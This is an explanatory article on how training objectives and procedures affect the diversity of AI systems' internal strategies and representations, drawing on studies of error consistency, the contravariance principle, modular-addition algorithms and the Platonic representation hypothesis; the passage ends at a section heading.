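# How training objectives shape the diversity of AI cognition

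## What counts as a different way of thinking in an AI system?

Developers build most current AI systems by training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a program until its outputs score well on some measure. Much of what these measures capture comes from people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict human writing. Further training then rewards answers that human raters prefer or that an automatic checker accepts as correct.

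Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and philosophy have asked how training objectives affect the range of ways AI systems solve problems. Training on human material could pull every system toward human methods or toward a common machine method that people do not use. It could also leave considerable variety that performance scores do not measure. The question is difficult partly because "different" is ambiguous. Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, and a change in training can make one model's solutions more uniform while making two developers' models less alike.

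### How training works

A neural network is a collection of simple processing units joined by connections. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual arrangement in its glossary. An input layer takes in the data, hidden layers transform it, and an output layer produces a response such as a label or an action. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter, and the weights determine what the network does with a given input.

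The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. For a network that labels photographs, it could be the rate of wrong labels. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights to improve that quantity. Most optimizers rely on backpropagation, which calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would improve or worsen the objective. The optimizer then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves it, and repeats with new examples. If two internal methods score equally well, the objective by itself does not favor either.

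Training also involves chance. Software sets the initial weights to random numbers and shuffles the examples during training. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Two runs with the same code, data and objective but different seeds begin with different weights and may end with different ones.

Five kinds of objective do most of the work in current systems.

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict each next word or word fragment in a huge body of mostly human text. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah, as summarized in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), pretraining teaches the model to simulate a distribution of personas, and later training selects and refines a single one, the helpful Assistant. If that is right, some narrowing is an intended result of later training.

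Imitating demonstrations uses the same arithmetic on a smaller, chosen set of examples. People write good answers or record expert moves in a game, and the network learns to reproduce them.

Preference training teaches a model from judgments of answers rather than from examples to copy. People compare two answers and pick the better one. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Developers can also have the model do part of the judging. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses such a method, as Fortune (2026) reported. People write a set of principles, and the model critiques and revises its own responses against them, so training does not rely on human feedback alone.

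In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and rewards a pass, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. RLVR is used to train "reasoning" models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to mid-2023 and describes the gain as pretrained models becoming able "to form their own chains of thought". In the simplest version of RLVR, the program checks only the final output, not the working that precedes it.

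Self-play uses the least human material. A program plays a game against copies of itself and is rewarded for winning. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on a chess system that plays in "a third, almost alien, way", unlike either a person or an ordinary chess program. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer said the system was strong because it had not learned from humans.

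A commercial chatbot usually goes through several of these stages in turn. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy sums up the resulting pressure as "solve the problem / get the upvote" and contrasts it with the survival pressure that shaped animals.

### Four levels of difference

A person can solve 25 × 16 in different ways. Long multiplication breaks it into 25 × 6 = 150 and 25 × 10 = 250, then adds the results. A shortcut splits 16 into 4 × 4, then computes 25 × 4 = 100 and 100 × 4 = 400. Someone who has seen the product often enough remembers the answer.

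The three give identical answers but differ in strategy, the sequence of steps that leads from problem to answer. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use "strategy" as a synonym for "algorithm" and give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in quite different ways but always produce the same output.

Representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input, is a level below strategy. Two networks could both take the 100 × 4 route while one encodes 25 as the digits 2 and 5 and the other encodes it as a quarter of a hundred. Pierucci and colleagues describe a less obvious encoding, found by Engels and others, in which some language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles. The models use these circles for sums that wrap around, such as three days after Saturday. Researchers have several measures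 of how similar two networks' representations are, and these sometimes give different results.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Their formal argument is that an idealised network has more possible internal properties than there are finite descriptions. This is true, but it leaves open whether any trained model uses properties that have no finite description. They treat that as an empirical question and propose looking for internal patterns that experimenters can locate and manipulate but cannot name.

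The last level is the weights. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the computation. A difference in weights alone is therefore little evidence that two systems think differently. Researchers use the term degeneracy more generally for cases where many different internal solutions perform the same task equally well.

A language model can also switch strategies between attempts, even though its weights stay the same. It normally picks each word partly at random, according to a set of probabilities, so it may go through 100 × 4 on one attempt and do long multiplication on the next.

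The answer 400 doesn't show which method produced it, but changing the problem might. For 37 × 43, there is no convenient hundred to use and few people or models will have memorized the product, while long multiplication works as before. Across many problems, each method makes different problems easy or hard. Still, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, similar errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies.

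Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, observe that leading models now produce verifiable proofs in advanced mathematics without directly reproducing the habits of human mathematicians, such as testing special cases and then generalising. The training data contain many proofs that people found this way, so a model can learn from the results of a method without adopting the method itself.

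Different wording does not always mean different thinking. "Four twenty-fives are a hundred, and four of those make 400" and "25 × 4 × 4 = 100 × 4 = 400" describe the same strategy. Counting distinct texts therefore overstates the number of distinct methods, so researchers who study the diversity of solutions try to group answers by approach. Written working is also only evidence of the strategy a model used, and sometimes weak evidence, because a model could retrieve 400 from memory and print a long multiplication above it.

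Differences in ability should be treated separately from differences in ways of thinking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single scale of intelligence and expect AI systems to combine superhuman and subhuman capacities in unfamiliar patterns. Such a pattern suggests unfamiliar methods but doesn't establish them, since a person who practises only one kind of sum will also have an odd mix of abilities.

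### Four kinds of variety

"Diversity" in AI systems can refer to any of four comparisons:

- between repeated answers from one model;
- between training runs, where a developer repeats the same recipe with a different seed or a small change;
- between the models of different developers;
- between AI systems and people.

Training can reduce diversity within each model while increasing it between models. Suppose two developers each have a model that solves 25 × 16 by long multiplication, by computing 100 × 4, or from memory, each a third of the time. The chance that two answers use different methods is 2/3, whether they come from the same model or from different ones. After further training, the first model always uses long multiplication and the second always computes 100 × 4. The chance of a difference is now zero within each model and one between them. In the pool of all answers, it has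 fallen from 2/3 to 1/2 because neither model answers from memory any more. If most people use long multiplication, the first model has also become more like humans and the second less like them. Whether training reduced diversity therefore depends on which of these comparisons is used.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) reviews studies of fiction writing and product design in which AI assistance raised individual creativity but reduced the diversity of the group. It also notes that language models tend to give more homogeneous responses than human populations do. This matters for pooled judgments, which can be accurate when individuals make different errors but are less so when they make similar ones.

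### What "human-like" selection selects for

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as we do. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. Brynjolfsson avoids the term "human-level" because it suggests that intelligence falls along one dimension, and he points out that a 1970s pocket calculator multiplies better than the most intelligent human.

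Even "human-like" has four different meanings as a target for training or for choosing between systems, and each rewards something different in the 25 × 16 case.

A developer may train a system to match human outputs, as in text prediction and training on demonstrations. If most worked solutions in the data use long multiplication, the model should learn to write long multiplication, though its internal computation could differ. A developer may instead train the system to produce outputs that people approve of. Raters who like clear working may then favour neatly laid-out steps, whether or not those steps produced the answer, while raters who want brevity may favour the answer alone.

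Passing tests that people have designed is a looser requirement. Any method that gives 400 is marked correct, so the tests influence the method only indirectly, through the choice of questions and the time or space allowed. Fitting human behavioural data is the tightest requirement, because the system has to reproduce what people do, including their slips and hesitations, so a perfect calculator would fail. Vision researchers have used a requirement similar to this fourth kind, with brain recordings among the targets. Kubilius and colleagues tested hundreds of network designs partly on how well their internal activity predicted the firing of neurons in monkeys looking at the same pictures, and arrived at a network called CORnet-S.

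These pressures conflict as soon as people are bad at something. A system with superhuman test scores cannot also match ordinary people's mistakes.

### Copying people or complementing them

Whether this is a concern depends on what AI is for. Lake and colleagues made the scientific case for human-like machines in 2016. People learn new concepts from very few examples, and the paper argued that they do so by building causal models of the world, whereas the neural networks of the time mostly found patterns that predicted a label. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) describes watching DeepMind's Atari-playing program learn Space Invaders. The gunship jittered uselessly for hours. The program eventually became very good, but it still seemed to him to lack any understanding of the game in terms of objects and rules.

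Those complaints concern systems from about a decade ago, and language models have since closed much of the gap on several of the tasks Lake and colleagues listed, including language understanding. Their general argument has held up better. Human cognition is the only flexible intelligence we know to be possible, so researchers who copy it at least know that what they are aiming for can exist. The standard reply, which Lake and colleagues themselves quote from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is that artificial flight succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds.

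Another argument for resemblance is that systems that reasoned as people do would be easier to check with the methods people already have. Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", well before they check each line, and that this works because human proofs with deep flaws usually have surface flaws too. AI-generated proofs can look flawless yet contain elementary errors. Proof assistants, programs that verify every logical step, would catch these errors, but translating a proof into the required form still takes about five to ten times as long as writing it. Anthropic also leans toward resemblance in its published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. The company expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given its training on human text, and thinks certain human-like qualities "may be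 actively desirable".

In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) doubt that human thinking is well defined enough to copy. People vary widely in memory, mental imagery and imagination, and nobody is best at everything. Since there are already plenty of humans, they argue, successful AI does necessary jobs that people do badly. Autopilots succeed because they do not get distracted, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, detects relationships that human scientists do not and perhaps cannot represent. They also object on moral grounds that a machine with a truly human-like psychology could suffer. They do want AIs to resemble people in one respect, as team players who know when to ask for help.

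Brynjolfsson objects on economic grounds that machines that replicate human work replace workers and weaken their bargaining power, whereas machines that do new things raise the value of the people who use them. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had leisure and unlimited clay pots, but they would still have lacked anything like modern medicine.

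Both halves of the complementary case depend on AI systems differing from people in helpful ways. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) states this dependence explicitly and does not treat complementarity as a decisive reason to keep humans involved in the long run. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) expresses hope that AI systems will keep alive hypotheses that human scientists would drop too early, but warns that models trained on the scientific literature may reproduce its consensus, including its errors. It recommends deliberately designing for diversity and treating disagreement between systems as a reason to run an experiment. That advice is useful only if the systems do disagree, which can be measured.

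### Error consistency

Since strategies leave traces in errors, a natural comparison is whether two systems fail on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency for this purpose. Mark every answer right or wrong, and find the share of items on which the two systems have the same mark. Accurate systems will often agree by luck, so the measure corrects for that. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and the score, written κ (kappa), is

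κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 is expected if the systems err independently, and a κ of 1 means they succeed and fail on the same items. A negative κ means they tend to fail on different items.

Take two models, A and B, each 80% accurate. By chance both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement. If they actually agree on 90%, then κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.69. In a set of 100 questions the two cases look like this:

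| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 90% agreement | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The last column matters most to anyone who uses model B to check model A. The number of questions that both models fail has risen from 4 to 15, even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete interpretation of κ. When two systems are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. Here it is as if B had copied 69% of its marks.

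They also show the measure's limits. If both systems are perfect, κ is undefined, and if only one is perfect, κ is zero whatever the other does. Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can be. A system with 90% accuracy and one with 60% can agree on at most 70% of items, compared with 58% by chance, so their κ cannot exceed about 0.29. Estimates of κ are also noisy, and even with 400 trials the 95% confidence interval can span about 0.2. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed well-known comparisons of vision models with people, the gap between humans and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

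Some items, such as a badly blurred photograph or a twelve-digit product, are hard for everyone, which raises κ even between systems with nothing else in common. Geirhos and colleagues hold that a κ of zero rules out a shared strategy, but that follows only if errors come from the strategy itself. Two people who both do long multiplication and occasionally drop a carry at random would score near zero even though they share a strategy.

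Subject to those cautions, early results showed little variety between AI systems and a large difference between AI and humans. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks trained on the same photograph collection, ImageNet. On pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, pairs of people averaged a κ of 0.331, while a standard network, ResNet-50, reached only 0.068 with people. The networks agreed with each other far more, with a κ as high as 0.793 on line drawings for two networks of quite different design.

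Newer systems have moved closer to humans on some tasks. *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of vision models on distorted images. On a test of visual grouping in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the strongest frontier models reached 0.54 to 0.59 with human observers, above the average of 0.489 between pairs of humans. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show a trend, but they rule out the general claim that machine errors are unlike human ones.

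All the networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared made much the same mistakes, even though their designs were quite different. This is puzzling because other researchers had found that copies of a single network, trained from different random seeds, often differ substantially on the inside.

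## How far does a task fix the solution a network learns?

One explanation for shared errors is that a hard task has few workable solutions, so networks that master it end up alike whatever their design. Cao and Yamins (2021) developed this idea in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* to explain why networks trained only to sort photographs into categories were, surprisingly, the best predictors at the time of neural activity in a monkey's visual cortex. The networks' training had included no brain data.

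### The contravariance principle

Cao, a philosopher, and Yamins, who builds computer models of the brain, proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer and less varied the systems that can perform it. They called this the contravariance principle.

The argument starts from a fixed type of network, with a given number of layers and units. Let S(A) be the set of all networks of that type that perform task A well, and S(B) the set for task B. A network that performs both tasks belongs to both sets, so

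S(A and B) = S(A) ∩ S(B),

where ∩ stands for the members that two sets share. The overlap cannot be larger than either set. Each added demand therefore removes some solutions or, if every remaining network already meets it, removes none. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B when every solution to A also solves B, which makes S(A) a part of S(B). With "harder" defined this way, they say, the principle is a tautology.

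Multiplication shows how a more demanding task leaves fewer solutions that work. A network can solve 25 × 16 by recalling the answer, by rewriting the problem as 100 × 4, or by long multiplication. If the task covers every product of two-digit numbers, the shortcut fails on most of them, but a memorized table of 8,100 products still works. For six-digit numbers the table would need 810 billion entries, so a network of modest size has to calculate. A large enough network could still memorize the table, so the argument requires specifying the type of network first.

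Cao and Yamins also infer that when fewer solutions are possible, those solutions will be more similar. This does not follow from the smaller number alone, because removing members from a set can leave the rest further apart on average. Two different numbers drawn from 1 to 100 differ by about 34 on average, but if only 1 and 100 remain, they differ by 99. Only experiments can establish whether hard tasks leave a cluster of similar solutions or a few scattered ones.

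The definition of "harder" is also limited because it ranks two tasks only when solving one guarantees solving the other. It cannot be used to compare the difficulty of chess and translation, for example. In practice, researchers use other measures, such as how much a network has to remember.

Cao and Yamins expect two systems that succeed at a hard task to resemble each other in the respects that matter for the task. They do not claim that any task has a unique solution, and they allow that some similarities may come from a shared history rather than from the task. They advise against the habit in neuroscience of reducing a task to its simplest version. A simplified task, such as telling two plain shapes apart on a grey background, has many dissimilar solutions, so a model that solves it may have little in common with a brain.

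A task specifies which outputs are correct, but many different computations can produce the same outputs. Training also specifies correct outputs only for the examples it includes, so it leaves the network's behaviour on other inputs open.

### One function, many implementations

Networks that learn the same task can differ trivially, such as in the order of the units in a layer, or more substantially. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks that had the same size and training settings and gave identical outputs during training, yet found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on one task with one objective also developed several internal structures, though the units that generate the slow theta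 rhythm largely remained relatively independent from run to run. In both studies, the task narrowed the range of solutions but still allowed several. Biologists had already used the term "degeneracy" for this phenomenon in nervous systems.

Modular addition is simple enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm a network uses for it. It is the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Networks learn it from examples of correct sums, usually on larger clock faces, such as one with 59 numbers.

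The "clock" algorithm adds angles:

1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° for each hour. The 9 goes at 270° and the 5 at 150°.
2. Add the angles. 270° + 150° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°.
3. Read off the number at 60°, which is 2.

A network stores a position on the circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, so the second step requires multiplication. The rule for the cosine is cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b. Here that gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

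Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an alternative that begins in the same way:

1. Place the numbers on the circle as before.
2. Average the two positions. The result is the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 9 and 5, it lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210°.
3. Work out which line through the center the midpoint lies on, and read the answer from that line.

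This works because every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on the same line, which runs from 210° through the center to 30°. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 is at 30°. Doubling either angle gives the angle of the answer, since 2 × 30° = 60° and 2 × 210° = 420°, or 60°. The lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza, and the network only needs to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

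Treating opposite slices as equivalent requires taking an absolute value, which turns both 3 and −3 into 3. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, but multiplying two inputs is harder for them. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected the pizza algorithm to be more likely in networks with no built-in tendency to multiply, and reported evidence that it is. If so, the network's design affects which of two solutions it learns when both fit the task equally well.

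A network can get every sum right with either algorithm, so testing more sums can't rule one of them out. But they leave different traces, because the midpoint algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm doesn't. It gets no information from two numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the center of the circle, which lies on every line. On a dial with an odd number of positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the signal is still weak for pairs that nearly are. Networks can compensate by using several circles, around which the numbers advance at different speeds.

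Researchers disagree more sharply about a generalization of the problem. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, and a network can learn which single shuffle is equivalent to two given shuffles in a row. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks extend the clock algorithm to such problems. In their account, the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers that acts like a rotation in several dimensions, and then multiply the matrices. All their networks used matrices from the same family, but the particular matrices varied from run to run.

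Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed networks trained to combine shuffles of five or six cards and reported a different algorithm. They found units that respond to large blocks of shuffles, such as all those that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to fifth, the combination moves the top card to fifth. Enough of these facts identify the combined shuffle. Both teams were explaining how networks solve the same problem, so their disagreement is partly about how to interpret a network, and some apparent variety between networks may come from differences in how researchers describe them.

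McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem describes when a number can be identified by its remainders. For example, every number from 0 to 11 has a unique pair of remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. The remainders are 0 and 1 for 9, and 2 and 1 for 5. Adding the matching remainders gives 2 and 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2, which is 9 + 5 modulo 12.

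Because 59 is prime, a dial with 59 numbers has no such divisors, but a network can use approximate ones. McCracken and colleagues examined a group of units in a pizza network from earlier work. The response of these units goes through 15 cycles over the 59 numbers, or one cycle every 3.93 numbers. A unit that responds strongly to one number therefore also responds strongly to the numbers four places away on either side, roughly as if it tracked the remainder after dividing by 4. Other groups have other spacings, and each group adds to the scores of the candidate answers. The same pattern appeared in a clock network.

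Whether the two networks solve the problem in the same way therefore depends on the level of description. Both group numbers into approximate remainder classes and combine the evidence. At a more detailed level, one multiplies coordinates while the other averages positions and takes absolute values. Similarly, Quicksort and Mergesort both sort a list by dividing it into parts, but a simple version of Quicksort becomes very slow on a list already in order, while Mergesort does not. The remainder description is useful for predicting which numbers a unit responds to, and the distinction between clock and pizza is useful for predicting which sums will produce a weak signal.

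### Behaviour outside the training examples

The other objection concerns what the task includes. Suppose a network receives three yes-or-no values as input and answers yes or no. There are 8 possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for answering them. Training on five of the inputs eliminates most of the rules, but 2³ = 8 still fit all five examples. On each of the three remaining inputs, four of those rules output yes and four output no.

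This is compatible with the contravariance principle, since each new example removes solutions. But the remaining solutions only have to fit the training data, and many more solutions may do that than solve the task the developer has in mind.

An early demonstration in language models used BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, training the already pretrained model further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small added output layer and in the order of the training examples.

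Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs similar to those used in training. On pairs in which the subject and object trade places, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words.

A model would produce this result if it answered yes whenever two sentences shared their words. That rule does well on ordinary pairs, where sentences that share words often do imply one another, but fails on every swapped pair. BERT is small by current standards and each copy had learned one narrow task, so the width of the range is only weak evidence about today's chatbots. It does show that models with the same benchmark score can behave very differently outside the benchmark.

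### Do harder tasks make networks more alike?

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the contravariance principle to a direct test with 3,400 networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own activity back in at each step, which gives it a form of memory. The networks learned one of four tasks common in neuroscience:

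- flip-flop memory, in which the network holds on to the latest signal from each of several channels;
- delayed discrimination, in which it compares the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay;
- sine wave generation, in which it produces a wave of a requested frequency;
- path integration, in which it keeps track of a position from speed and direction of movement.

In each condition the researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. They stopped training each network shortly after its error fell below a fixed threshold, so the networks were about equally good at the task.

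They then measured how much the networks differed at three levels. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied. To compare dynamics, or how internal activity changes over time, they fitted an approximate law of motion to each network's activity and compared the laws. To compare weights, they reordered the units of one network to match another as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance between the two sets of weights.

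Tasks were made harder by adding parallel channels. Delayed discrimination was also tested with a longer delay, and with an extra output that reported the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its direction. Each of these changes made the networks more alike in their dynamics and in their behaviour on longer trials, but less alike in their weights.

The researchers also varied the number of units, the strength of regularization, and the strength of feature learning. Regularization is a penalty during training that favors simpler or sparser weights. The strength of feature learning is how much training reshapes the network's random initial features to suit the task. A network can solve some tasks while barely changing these features.

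| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | falls | rises | falls |
| Stronger feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Larger network | falls | falls | falls |
| More regularization | falls | falls | falls |

The first row supports the contravariance principle for dynamics and behaviour but goes against it for weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks move weights further from their random starting values, so networks with different starting weights end up further apart. They found that weights did change more during training on harder tasks.

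In the second row, the networks' internal activity on familiar inputs became more similar, while their behaviour on longer, unfamiliar trials became more varied. The researchers suspect that strong feature learning fits a network too closely to the training examples.

The larger networks in this experiment were more alike at every level, even though they had more solutions available. A larger network can do anything a smaller one can by leaving some units unused, which is why Cao and Yamins had suggested small networks as another way to narrow the possibilities. The number of available solutions doesn't by itself determine how similar trained networks will be, because training evidently reaches some solutions far more often than others. The finding depends on holding the strength of feature learning constant, since widening a standard network tends to weaken feature learning and can make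 the dynamics more varied.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers who want a diverse population of networks to use small networks or weaken feature learning. The table suggests, though, that weaker feature learning makes dynamics more varied but behaviour on longer trials less varied.

The evidence also has limits. Adding channels mostly gives a network more copies of the same problem rather than a new kind of demand. The only unfamiliar condition the behavioural measure covers is longer trials. When Huang and colleagues compared static representations instead of dynamics, the four factors did not have the same effects.

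A task may have solutions that ordinary training rarely finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains a series of networks on the same task and penalizes each new network if its activity can be predicted linearly from that of earlier ones. Standard networks often store information in stable patterns of activity, but the later networks in the series stored it in patterns that continually changed. Some of them also did better in difficult conditions outside the training range. Some of the agreement between ordinary training runs therefore comes from the training procedure and would disappear under a different one.

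### When a hard task does force similarity

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to prove when a task must make networks similar internally. They distinguish two degrees of similarity between corresponding layers of two networks. In weak alignment, a linear formula converts one layer's activity into the other's, so a unit in one network may correspond to a mixture of units in the other. In strong alignment, individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

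Their first result is that weak alignment at two neighboring layers implies strong alignment of every unit that the task uses. An example with two ReLU units in each network shows why. The first network's units receive x and y, and the second's receive x + y and x − y. A linear formula converts either pair into the other, so the networks are weakly aligned before the ReLUs are applied. Each ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, which puts a crease in its output where its input crosses zero. The first network has creases along x = 0 and y = 0, and the second has them along the diagonals. A linear formula can't move a crease, so two networks that are also weakly aligned at the next layer must have their creases in the same places, provided that layer uses all the units.

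This leads to a measure of difficulty. Let m be the smallest number of such units a layer needs to solve the task to a given standard, and let d be the number of units in the layer. If the two networks are exactly weakly aligned at both layers, the share of matched units is at least m/d. For example, if m is 60 and d is 100, at least 60% of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network.

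That result assumes weak alignment without explaining it. A further theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, offers an explanation for minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, the alignment spreads backward through the earlier layers and becomes strong. The exceptions are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

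That conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. Trained networks may have redundant units, and training could favor the exceptions because it does not sample weight settings evenly. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this, but they leave testing both assumptions to future work. They argue that large models probably use a good share of the units in each layer, since making models bigger keeps improving their predictions. Measuring that share would require experiments such as removing units and retraining.

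They also claim that the results of Huang and colleagues support their view. They argue that a hard task fixes the computation, while the weights can still vary through reordered units, changes of scale, and redundant or unused units. This explanation does not fully fit the results, because the weight comparison had already allowed for reordering, and the recurrent networks used tanh units, whose behaviour changes when their inputs are rescaled. Redundant and unused units could still account for some of the variation, but the zippering theorem assumes there is no redundancy.

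### Small differences early in training

If several solutions remain, something has to determine which one a training run reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) investigated how small a difference can determine this. They made two copies of a partly trained network and slightly changed the weights of one. They then finished training both on the same examples in the same order, so any later difference between the copies came from that change.

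To test whether the copies had reached the same solution, the researchers blended their weights in various proportions. Blends of two networks from the same region of good solutions also perform well. If the blends perform worse than the originals, a barrier separates the two networks. In an image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

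Reordering the units did not remove the barriers, and copies separated by higher barriers had less similar internal representations. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence of real functional differences. A barrier alone would be weak evidence of different strategies, because blending two clock networks that use different circles might fail, just as blending a clock network with a pizza network probably would.

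Larger batches of examples, a slower increase in step size at the start of training, and wider, shallower networks all reduced the divergence between the two copies, while the popular optimizer Adam increased it. Combining two stabilizing changes did not eliminate the divergence. Divergence can be useful when the copies' predictions are combined. Less similar copies usually made a more accurate pair, although this did not hold for one type of fine-tuned image model.

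Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks that started from random weights. Longer pretraining made the outcome of fine-tuning more predictable in the image classifiers, but not always in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model that generates text, on school-level math problems, longer pretraining also made it less stable in some cases. They suspect that long pretraining can fit a model so closely to its original data that small changes disrupt it more easily.

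In all these comparisons, the networks shared an objective. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that networks trained on different objectives, such as labeling pictures and predicting text, will also come to represent the world in similar ways.

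## Do models trained on different objectives form the same representations?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they represent the same things in increasingly similar ways, even when their training data and objectives differ. The claim is about how much different developers' models vary, but it also bears on how AI systems differ from people, because the paper cites similarities between networks and brains as further support.

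The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, starts from the idea that all data are partial records of one world. A photograph of a red ball on a table and a sentence describing it can come from the same scene. A network that handles either photographs or sentences very well needs information about the things that produced them, so its representations should approach "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see shadows on a wall but not the objects that cast them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses carry different information. Touch conveys a ball's shape but not its color, so models with different inputs may never form identical representations.

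### The original evidence and the proposed causes

Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models with various designs, objectives and training sets by their performance on a benchmark of many visual tasks. The models in the best-performing groups had the most similar representations.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision and language models by giving pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, matched the language models better than other vision models did. This match weakened after the CLIP models were trained further to label photographs, so the objective still made a difference.

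Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks, which is the contravariance principle applied to general-purpose models. The second is capacity. Two small networks may reach different approximations to the best solution, whereas two large ones are more likely to reach the solution itself. The third is a bias toward simple solutions. According to the summary in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), this bias grows stronger as networks and their training data grow.

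The evidence fits all three causes but can't separate them, because the more capable models also tend to be larger, newer and trained on more data.

### Comparing two models by their neighbors

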